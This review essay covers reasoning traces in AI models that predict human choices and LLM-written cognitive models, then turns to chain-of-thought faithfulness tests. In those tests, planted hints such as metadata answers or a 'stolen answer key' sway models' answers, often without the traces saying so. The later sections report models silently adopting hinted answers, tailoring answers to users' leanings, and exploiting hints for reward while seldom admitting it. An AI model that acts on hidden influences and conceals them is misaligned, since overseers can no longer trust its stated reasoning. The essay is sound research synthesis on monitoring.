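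The traces improved much less than the forecasts. During training, complexity aversion, the only reason that mattered, rose from about 16th to about 6th among the reasons the traces cited most often. A psychologist who ranked the causes by how often the traces mentioned them would therefore have gotten the ranking wrong, even though the forecasts were nearly perfect.

In some of the traces that correctly identified complexity as a relevant feature of the gambles, the model also gave an unfounded psychological explanation for its effect. One trace attributed the avoidance of complicated options to "decision fatigue and heuristic shortcuts", but no people had made these choices, and the percentages came from a ratio of two whole numbers.

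Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the traces moved in the right direction, and reasonably suggest that the irrelevant reasons were left over from the prompt, which still asked about human choices. A trace may also mention risk aversion in passing but base its forecast on complexity, in which case counting mentions understates how much the model had learned. But Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of prompt and the same counting method for the traces about real people, so the same doubts apply to those traces. Complexity aversion appears only 11 times in the human table, and this experiment suggests that such a low count is poor evidence that it didn't matter.

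Another experiment used artificial data in which everyone chose the gamble with the higher expected value, and choices split evenly when the two were equal. The traces soon concentrated, correctly, on calculating and comparing expected values. "Rational choice theory" and "all-or-nothing thinking" also became common, and they describe the data fairly well. But risk aversion, which had no effect on these choices, was still the second most common reason. Herd behaviour, the bandwagon effect and consensus bias were all in the top ten. The model seems to have attributed the unanimous choices to people copying each other.

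Zhu and colleagues also tried random percentages, spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best strategy is to answer 50% every time, which misses by 25 points on average. The model learned to do this, and its traces degenerated into nonsense in several languages. It is somewhat reassuring that the model didn't invent a persuasive theory of random numbers. But when every trace leads to the same forecast, sensible text earns no more reward for accuracy than gibberish. Human choices mix pattern and noise, so the pattern would keep the traces coherent, and they could still contain confident explanations of the noise.

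### Could this training find a new theory?

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model already knows, it is unlikely to produce an entirely new theory. Zhu and colleagues give the example of prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and misjudge probabilities. They think reinforcement learning alone would probably not have led a model trained only on earlier text to discover prospect theory.

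The experiment on complexity fits this view, since complexity aversion already appeared in the model's reasons at the start and training made it more common. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model might still apply ideas from physics or computer science to human behaviour in new ways. But their analysis would have had trouble detecting this, because GPT-4.1 could only label the traces with existing psychological terms.

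A new theory might be a new combination of familiar parts. Prospect theory, for example, combines ideas that a model could express separately, such as a reference point and a curve that distorts probabilities. But the reward depends on a single percentage, so a vague trace that ends in 70% gets the same reward as a precise new theory that ends in 70%. Training therefore favours the precise theory only if it forecasts better across many problems.

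### Theories written as code

A language model can instead write its theory as a short computer program that calculates the probability of each choice from the information a participant saw. Researchers can then test the theory directly, because the program's predictions follow from its stated rules. With a reasoning trace, however, the language model still has to turn the words into a numerical prediction, by a process the trace may not describe.

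In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model in an evolutionary search, in which the better programs become the starting point for new ones. They applied it to data from three species learning which options brought rewards. For each species, the search found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best existing psychological models.

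*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler procedure called GeCCo. The language model reads a description of an experiment and some participants' choices, then writes three candidate programs. Ordinary statistical software fits each program to the choices of other participants, and the language model sees the best one before trying again. After ten rounds, the researchers test the best program on a third group of participants.

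They scored the programs with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the probability that the program gives to the choices people actually made. Lower is better, and each extra parameter raises the score.

In one experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The best program had a BIC of 39.4, compared with 52.0 for the best published model. It gave more weight to the more reliable experts, with one parameter controlling how much more. The published model used four parameters for this. Each participant made 96 choices, so the BIC penalty for three extra parameters is 3 × ln(96), or about 13.7 points, slightly more than the 12.6-point difference between the scores. The program's advantage therefore seems to come from its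 simplicity rather than a closer fit to people's choices.

The programs also matched or beat the published models in experiments on learning, planning and memory, although the difference in planning was not statistically significant. They predicted choices better than Centaur in learning and memory, and about as well in the other two.

Rmus and colleagues also tested their method on artificial choices. When the choices came from a rule that considers one feature at a time, or from a rule that compares the options across all their features, the language model wrote programs with that rule's key idea. This is a much better result than complexity aversion's sixth place in the traces, but the comparison is loose because the tests used different rules and models.

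The results for artificial learning data were more mixed. The language model correctly found a rule that learns at different speeds from good and bad surprises. However, the example program in the prompt for the human learning task already had this feature, so the artificial test was easy if it used the same example. In another case, the true rule included a tendency to repeat earlier choices. The language model instead wrote a program in which the value of options fades over time, a different mechanism that can produce similar behaviour.

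Writing out reasoning doesn't seem to have been essential for producing these programs. Rmus and colleagues compared ordinary language models with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They call reasoning ability one of the two main drivers of performance, but its estimated benefit was only about 0.27 BIC points and not statistically significant, and feedback on earlier programs mattered far more.

*Centaur* used the same experiment to test one of several explanations DeepSeek-R1 had produced, which the researchers picked because it caught their attention. It said that people count positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. The researchers turned this explanation into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is similar to the BIC and also better when lower. The formula scored 181.7, far worse than the Centaur model's 72.5.

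They then replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average. For each product,

score = σ × (1r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.25r₃ + 0.125r₄) + (1 − σ) × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄),

where each r is 1 if that expert approves the product and 0 otherwise, starting with the most reliable expert. The parameter σ measures how much a person favours the more reliable experts. Suppose only the best expert approves product A, while the second and third approve product B. A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.25σ, so a person whose σ is above 0.8 will tend to choose A. DeepSeek-R1's original explanation implies that everyone will favour B. The new formula's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

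Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated this process in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. They gave the reasoning model Qwen3-32B the code for a simple theory, along with choices that Centaur had predicted better, and asked it to improve the code. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7 and the best was 71.7. The researchers instructed Qwen3 to return only the code, so they judged the theory by its predictions and ignored the model's account of how it had arrived at it. The best score is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of 30 runs and the programs seem to have been revised and scored on the same choices.

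Several of these programs fit the rated-product data about equally well. They all give extra weight to the more reliable experts, which makes it more credible that people do so in some form. But their formulas differ, so they can't all literally describe what people do in their heads.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in explanations of individual mistakes. The researchers studied puzzles in which people work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They gave a language model a person's wrong answer, and the model suggested small changes to a correct program. The researchers ran each changed program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

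This worked for 49% of the mistakes LeGris and colleagues considered, with a median of two programs for each distinct wrong answer. For example, a person might have looked for the rarest colour and applied the wrong operation to it, or assumed that the colour was always green. If both rules lead to the same grid, we can't tell from the answer alone which one the person used. The researchers say that the programs do not describe how people arrived at their rules, and suggest recording people thinking aloud to learn more.

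But a program can be tested on evidence that the search didn't use. LeGris and colleagues ran theirs on the examples each person had seen. About 21% of the mistakes they had reproduced came from rules that worked on some examples but not all. In the puzzles with human-written solutions, 41% of these partly successful rules worked on the first example or first few and failed on later ones. This suggests that some people settle on a rule early and don't check it against the remaining examples. Researchers could test this by changing the order of the examples.

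Good predictions don't guarantee a sensible program either. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) used a search that rejected programs with an invalid structure and removed redundant parameters. Without structural checking, the programs tended to violate basic constraints on behaviour and were less consistently linked to separate measures of people's cognition.

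*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) points out that program searches using a language model inherit biases from the model's training data, while methods that look for equations directly in behavioural data can express fewer kinds of theory. Still, there is some evidence that program search can produce new ideas. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes a method that favours programs that are both accurate and short. The programs made new predictions about learning, and the researchers confirmed some of these predictions by reanalysing existing data, which is stronger evidence for a theory than a good fit to the choices used to develop it.

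### Trace length and human response time

Some researchers have looked for a connection between traces and human thought using only the length of the trace, not its content. If a model writes more on problems that people take longer to answer, the same problems may be difficult for both.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested this with 120 people and 160 very short stories. Each story gave a beginning and an end, and people chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. Seven reasoning models answered the same questions. Longer stories take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing the models' traces with people's response times.

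The correlation between trace length and response time averaged 0.42 across the models, so trace length accounted for roughly 18% (0.42 squared) of the remaining variation in response times. Individual models' correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Response times are noisy, so no model could explain all of their variation, and even the strongest explained only about 35% of what could be explained.

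People and models also tended to make mistakes on the same stories. People were right 82.5% of the time when DeepSeek-R1 was right, but 47.8% when it was wrong. This overlap makes it more likely that the models and people were responding to the same difficulties.

The correlation doesn't show that people and models dealt with those difficulties in the same way. A steep hill slows both a cyclist and a truck, though they are powered differently. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made a related objection to an earlier study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues, which had found similar correlations in seven other tasks. They argued that the study's conclusions depended on assuming the correlations were causal. Arthur does not claim that the mechanisms are the same, and presents the result as an observed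 pattern that similar constraints on people and models might explain.

It is also uncertain how much the pattern depends on training a model to reason. The correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model prompted to think step by step, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The stories had correct answers, unlike most choices between gambles, so the result may not apply to Zhu and colleagues' traces. Even if it does, two traces of the same length can give opposite reasons for the same choice, so a long trace about loss aversion could correctly indicate that people found a gamble difficult but be wrong about why.

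## Do people's own stated reasons do better?

A psychologist who doubts a model's account of why people took the sure $27 could ask them. Language models make this practical for thousands of reports, which researchers once had to classify by hand. Given what someone said or wrote about a choice, a model can usually tell which option that person picked. But the report may simply reveal the choice, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. None of the studies below compared people's reasons with a model's invented reasons for the same choices, so they give only indirect evidence about which predicts better.

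### Thinking aloud before a choice

Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, asked 72 undergraduates to make 19 choices from Kahneman and Tversky's original work on prospect theory. The students thought aloud before pressing a button. The researchers then had GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, with no training on the task, predict each choice from the question and the transcript.

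GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of choices correctly with the transcripts and 51.1% without them, which is about chance. Nearly all the language models given transcripts predicted better than prospect theory, expected utility theory and two neural networks, even though the researchers had fitted those four to the students' other choices.

In a larger experiment, 468 people each thought aloud while working through 60 to 100 gambles from choices13k. After fine-tuning on 5% of the training data, Llama 2 70B predicted 69.4% of choices from the transcripts. Prospect theory needed about 85% of the data to do as well. The same three researchers report in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* that the advantage over cognitive models and neural networks held across 44,038 transcripts.

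These contests are uneven, because the language model reads what the person said about the very choice it has to predict, while prospect theory sees only the gamble. Someone who says "I'll go with the safe one" before pressing the button has already announced the answer. Xie and colleagues do not describe removing such statements. Suppose a share *s* of the transcripts announced the choice and the rest were useless, leaving GPT-4 at 51.1% on those. Its accuracy would be

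s + (1 − s) × 0.511,

which reaches 83% when *s* is about 0.65. So if two-thirds of the students had announced their choice, that alone could explain the result. The true share is unknown, and the transcripts may well have contained useful reasons too.

This method is also limited in practice because forecasters need a transcript of someone thinking aloud for every choice, and by the time people finish thinking aloud, they have nearly decided.

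### Reasons written after a choice

In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) collected written reports instead. In a Berlin laboratory, 86 people made 20 choices between gambles and, after each one, typed how and why they made it. Half of the 1,720 reports had 27 words or fewer. One choice raised or lowered each participant's pay by up to €3, so unlike the choices13k workers, these participants could lose a little money.

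The researchers drew up 47 possible reasons, each with a description in words and a rule that picks an option. In the earlier choice between a sure $27 and a gamble paying $25 or $92, "minimum outcome" picks the sure sum and "maximum outcome" picks the gamble. For each report, the language model Qwen3-235B rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that the person had used each reason. Ratings of 80 or more counted as a match, and a typical report matched seven reasons.

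Each matched reason then counted as one vote for the option it favoured. If five favoured the sure sum and two the gamble, the predicted choice was the sure sum. These predictions agreed with people's real choices 95% of the time, up from "over 92%" in the preprint.

In 95% of cases, the reasons the model found pointed to the option the person had taken. This doesn't show that they were the person's true reasons, which nobody knows. A model that read "I took the 27 to be safe" and marked every reason favouring the sure sum would score just as well.

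Fuławka and colleagues told the model to ignore any mention of the choice, but it may not have done so. A separate analysis predicted 84% of choices from a numerical summary of each report's text, without identifying any reasons. The researchers rightly take this as evidence that the reports are informative, but it also means that high agreement is a poor test of whether the model identified the right reasons. A better test would delete or reverse the stated choices and check whether the model still found the same reasons.

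### Predicting choices without a report

Leakage is much less of a problem when the reasons have to predict choices that come without a report. Fuławka and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of the choices and counted how often each reason appeared in the reports on the rest. They then used these counts as weights in a vote:

prediction = sign of Σ fᵣvᵣ,

where fᵣ is how often reason *r* appeared, and vᵣ is +1 if it favours option A in the new choice, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither.

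| Basis of the prediction | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Reasons pooled across all reports | 65.1% |
| The same person's reasons in other problems | 65.1% |
| Other people's reasons in the same problem | 76.3% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to these data | 73.1% |
| Prospect theory, with its 1992 settings | 74.8% |

Predictions based on people's stated reasons were 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points more accurate than prospect theory's, a gain of less than one correct prediction per person over 20 choices. Adding each participant's type raised the accuracy slightly, to 76.8%. The preprint said the reasons outperformed prospect theory, but the published paper's introduction calls the two "on par".

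Even this small gain may have little to do with the reasons people stated. The researchers also inferred reasons from choices alone, by assigning each person every reason that would have led to the option they chose. Within a given problem, these inferred reasons predicted choices as well as the stated ones. The stated reasons did better in some other comparisons, by at most 3.5 points. Prospect theory also has to predict from a general formula, whereas the problem-by-problem method uses data on how other people handled the same gamble. A rule that predicts whatever most other participants chose would be a fairer rival, but the comparison doesn't include one.

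More surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that knowing the reasons a person gave in other problems was no better than knowing everyone's reasons pooled together. Fuławka and colleagues explain this by showing that the reasons depended mainly on the problem. People wrote about safety when one option was certain, and about the payoffs when the two gambles had similar probabilities. If that is right, a theory that gives each person one fixed way of choosing leaves out an important influence, the problem itself.

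Stated reasons narrowed down the explanations. Predictions from stated reasons relied on the equivalent of about 25 of the 47 reasons, compared with about 40 for predictions from inferred reasons. This helps someone building a theory, provided that people mentioned the reasons that mattered.

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, found a more direct benefit. They gave a language model some of the 72 students' choices, with or without the transcripts, and had it write a program to predict each student's choices. They then scored the programs on ten other choices, which the programs had to predict from the gambles alone. The transcripts improved the scores for 59.7% of the students. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight, but the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001),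 so the gains must have been larger than the losses.

For 69.4% of the students, the program also had a different structure when the model had seen the transcripts. Many switched from directly comparing the options to working out a value for each one first. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often two searches without transcripts would have produced different structures. The search also used scores on the ten choices to pick its best programs, which probably inflates the results in both conditions.

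### Telling more than we can know

The best-known attack on self-reports is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people often can't observe what influenced them and instead give whatever cause seems plausible. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

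In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Most students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

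Nisbett and Wilson also cite a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords hanging too far apart to reach at once. Most were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. When Maier also gave people a useless hint, they credited that one instead.

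Outsiders who had only read about some of these experiments predicted much the same influences as participants had reported, including the mistaken ones. If participants had been observing their own minds, they should have known something the outsiders didn't.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also expect people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Payoffs and probabilities are noticeable and plausible reasons for choosing a gamble, so people's reports about gambles may be more accurate than their reports about stockings. But people are still unlikely to report that they chose a gamble because it was on the right of the screen.

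### Asking at the right moment

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on how researchers ask for it. In their model, people can report what they are currently attending to because it is in short-term memory, so they need no theory about themselves to say it aloud. They may have forgotten it if researchers ask later, and they can only guess about things they never attended to.

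On this view, people couldn't have answered many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions from memory. A student who said "Tide" couldn't remember whether they would have said it without the word pairs, because finding that out requires comparing groups of students. Asking "why" is also risky, because the cause may never have passed through the person's mind.

Ericsson and Simon cite better results from studies in which people stated a rule as they worked. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Such tasks are unusually favourable to accurate self-report because people are looking for a rule they can put into words, whereas a preference for one gamble over another may not involve such a rule.

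By these standards, Xie and colleagues' transcripts are better evidence about thinking, even though they may reveal the choice. Fuławka and colleagues helpfully asked soon after each choice, but asking for reasons invites guessing. They also asked for written answers, and Ericsson and Simon cite a study suggesting that people evaluate and censor their ideas more when writing than when speaking.

Even a good report can leave things out. Automatic steps may never reach short-term memory, so someone who doesn't mention a factor may still have been influenced by it.

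### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used sleight of hand to make people explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it.

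Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps, and no more than 26% even including those they reported later. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, while others described the face they had originally chosen. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

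Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version in Singapore, where the immediate detection rate was 16.9%. But the detection rate depends on the design. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered people's ratings of faces by three points out of ten, and participants missed only about 41% of the changes.

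Some participants may also notice the swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured pupil size in most of their 64 participants, because pupils widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything, and participants often failed to report swaps they had detected. Some comparisons involved few people, only 11 in one case, but the result weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose.

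The explanations would be unreliable even if participants noticed the swap and justified the wrong photograph out of politeness. They would still be giving convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make, and a researcher couldn't tell this from the transcript.

### When people do know

The strongest recent evidence in favour of self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies involved 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

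The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without them. People were less accurate about *how* they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had used a shortcut. (*Self-Interpretability* reports a similar ability in language models, which can state decision weights they have learned.)

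Morris and colleagues also ran a harder version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, showing observers all of a participant's choices and paying them to work out the weights accurately. The participants were still more accurate, so they seem to have known something that observers couldn't infer from their choices. This doesn't refute the stockings study, because the nine attributes were in plain view and plausible reasons for choosing a home.

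### Using human reports to judge a model's account

Like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, a language model explaining other people's choices may give the same reasons those people give, even when the reasons are wrong. Agreement between a model's reasoning trace and people's reports is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

Disagreement between a model's reasons and people's own is also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues' trained model cited expected value and risk aversion most often. Fuławka and colleagues often found cautious reasons in people's reports, but seldom expected value. People may rarely calculate it, or they may weigh payoffs and probabilities without describing this in a way the model would detect. The two studies also used different gambles.

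A trace also shouldn't have to sound like a person. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared the recorded thoughts of students using tutoring software with models' imitations of them, and found the imitations too coherent, wordy and confident. Training could remove those differences without making the reasons any more accurate.

A fairer comparison would test people's stated reasons and model-written reasons as rival theories of how people choose. Researchers could record people's thoughts during some choices, have a model write reasons for the same choices, and remove every statement of what the person chose. They could then use each set of reasons to build a forecaster and test both forecasters on new gambles, without any reports from the people choosing. To test whether the reasons caused the choices, researchers would also have to change the gambles. If people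 took the $27 because it was certain, as they say, fewer should take it when it becomes a 99% chance of $27.27, which has almost the same expected value.

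## Do reasoning traces mention what changed the model's answer?

Many reasoning traces leave out a cue that changed the model's answer, just as people often leave out what influenced them when they explain a choice. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, didn't mention the position of the stockings. To test models, researchers add a cue to the prompt and, if it changes the answer, check whether the trace mentions it. The share of traces that mention the cue varies so much with the model, the cue and the method of judging that a single percentage means little on its own.

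### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. The researcher then asks it again with a cue towards a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and usually makes sure that this option is wrong. If the answer moves to the cued option, the cue seems to have influenced the model, so the researcher keeps that case and discards the rest. Someone then reads the remaining traces, usually with the help of another language model, and counts how many acknowledge the cue:

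score = traces that acknowledge the cue ÷ answers that moved to the cued option.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and switches to the cued option on 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge the cue. The score is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The score doesn't measure how easily cues sway the model. A model that switched on only 4 questions and acknowledged the cue once would also score 25%, although it followed a cue without acknowledging it on 3 questions instead of 30.

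### Switches that would have happened anyway

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so an answer can change even without a cue. Some of the 40 switches may have happened this way, in which case the cue had no influence for the trace to mention. Researchers can estimate how many by repeating the questions without the cue. If 4 of the 100 answers move to the same options anyway, the cue accounts for only about 36 switches, and the score becomes 10 ÷ 36, or about 28%.

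Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, apply the correction to a slightly different measure. They take the share of all questions on which the model follows the cue without acknowledging it, then subtract how often it picks the cued option when there is no cue. In the example, that is 30% − 4%, or 26%. Both calculations assume that the trace never acknowledges the cue when the model switches by accident.

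The correction matters most when the model is unsure of the answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked three small open models the same questions up to 500 times with and without a hint. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by roughly the same factor, however likely that answer had been beforehand:

odds with the hint = odds without it × e^Δ,

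where Δ depends on the question, the hinted option and the supposed source of the hint. If a model picks C 20% of the time and Δ is 1, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, and the model now picks C about 40% of the time. Half of the answers that match the hint would have matched it anyway, and a researcher who asks only once each way can't tell which half.

The models in that study followed hints from a professor most often, but a hint from the user's dog worked about as well as one from a friend. One trace included the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition." In two of the models, a hint raised the odds of the hinted answer even when the prompt described its source as never right.

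### Early results

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included answers suggested by a supposed expert and patterns in the worked examples before the question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically changed the models' answers to difficult reasoning problems, but the explanations did not mention them.

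Reasoning models did somewhat better than those models, which wrote out steps only because the prompt asked them to. In one test, a black square marked the correct answer in each worked example and then marked one option in the real question. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three reasoning models acknowledged using the square 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model.

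Anthropic published the best-known figures in April 2025, from tests with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Young notes that, in the same study, models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are now old, and later tests have given very different results, even for DeepSeek-R1.

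### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions, mostly on academic subjects. Five of the six hints were written statements that a professor favoured an answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, that it appeared in the question's metadata, that the automatic grader expected it, or that someone had obtained it by breaking into the answer key. The sixth hint rearranged the options, and Young left it out of the main scores because it added no text for a trace to mention.

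The five worded hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had almost no relationship with this rate.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A published score therefore reflects the particular experiment at least as much as the model.

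Young counted every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint, without correcting for chance. Setting the models to give their most likely wording should have limited accidental switches, but any extra text in a prompt can change an answer, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, which are the text most users read. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the gap doesn't show that the models were hiding anything, because a final answer is usually brief and may give no reasons.

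### Does mentioning a hint count as admitting its influence?

Suppose a trace reads, "The professor suggests B, but let me check," and then gives other reasons for B. It mentions the hint but presents the answer as independent of it. The score can change greatly depending on whether this counts as an acknowledgment.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares methods of judging the same 10,276 traces. One method accepted any trace that contained a phrase from a list, such as "the professor suggested", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

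| Hint | Phrase list, then three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

With the professor hints, the methods agreed on 56.5% of traces, but they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance, given how often each of them accepted a trace. Cohen's kappa expresses this as

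κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

which gives 0.028 ÷ 0.463, or 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The disagreement was almost entirely in one direction. The phrase-list method accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that the phrase-list method rejected.

The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 with the phrase-list method, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude as the judge, at 68.3%.

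Which method is better depends on the aim. A passing mention of a hint may be enough to warn a reader that the hint was present, but it isn't enough to show why the model answered as it did. Both methods can also make plain mistakes. For example, the panel of three models saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, perhaps 1,000 tokens, although one of the tested models typically wrote more than 3,800 tokens. The panel would have missed an acknowledgment near the end.

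### Newer models and harder hints

Dhoot and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 11 models, they selected 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, so that it would have less need for a hint. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a block of metadata.

All 11 models followed the simple hint more often than chance, and many of the traces did not acknowledge it. After correction for chance, the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it ranged from 3% for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38% for GPT-5.5. These figures are rough because there were so few questions. GPT-5.5's may also be too high, because a published summary of a trace could leave out an acknowledgment. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026),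 a separate study, excluded commercial models because their full traces are not public.

The more complicated hints required a calculation. For example, the metadata might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters standing for numbers from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. The rate at which most models followed hints without acknowledging them fell close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but it almost always did the calculation openly.

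Scott Emmons and colleagues had found the same pattern in Gemini models in 2025. They argued that a model can't use a hint without mentioning it if it needs written steps to work the hint out. That is probably part of the explanation, but Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually showed the calculation even for puzzles they could solve without writing anything. A model may also ignore a complicated hint because it can't decode it or is less inclined to follow it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

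The standard for acknowledgment also depended on how complicated the hint was. For simple hints, the judge looked for any reference to the planted answer or reliance on it. For complicated hints, it only checked whether the trace included the calculation. A trace could pass without mentioning that the hint decided the answer.

The researchers also examined OLMo 3, whose developers have published copies from each stage of its training. After the model had learned from example responses, it followed a simple hint on 19% of questions, and about 43% of those cases counted as unacknowledged. One trace at this stage ended, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why." After training on preferences between responses, the model followed the hint less often, on 15% of questions, but 57% of those cases were unacknowledged. In its traces, the model now tended to give a new argument for the hinted answer and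 present it as its own idea.

Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate at which the model followed the planted answer to 10%, without clearly changing the unacknowledged share. But in about three-quarters of the cases counted as unacknowledged at this last stage, the trace still mentioned the planted metadata, so a reader could tell that the model had noticed it. Often the trace discussed a made-up success rate that appeared beside the planted answer.

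### Cues from emails and other tools

A model working as an assistant may find a cue by itself, for example when it searches the user's email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether finding a cue this way affects what the trace mentions. They asked 15 open models about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included text that indicated the user's leanings, such as being liberal or conservative. The text either stated the preference or only implied it, as a set of browsing records might. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool (a program that the model can call for information).

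The researchers looked for more than a mention of the preference. The trace had to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. From this they calculated how often an answer followed the preference without such a record:

unrecorded following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision).

If half of the answers follow the user's preference and 60% of their traces record that decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without recording it.

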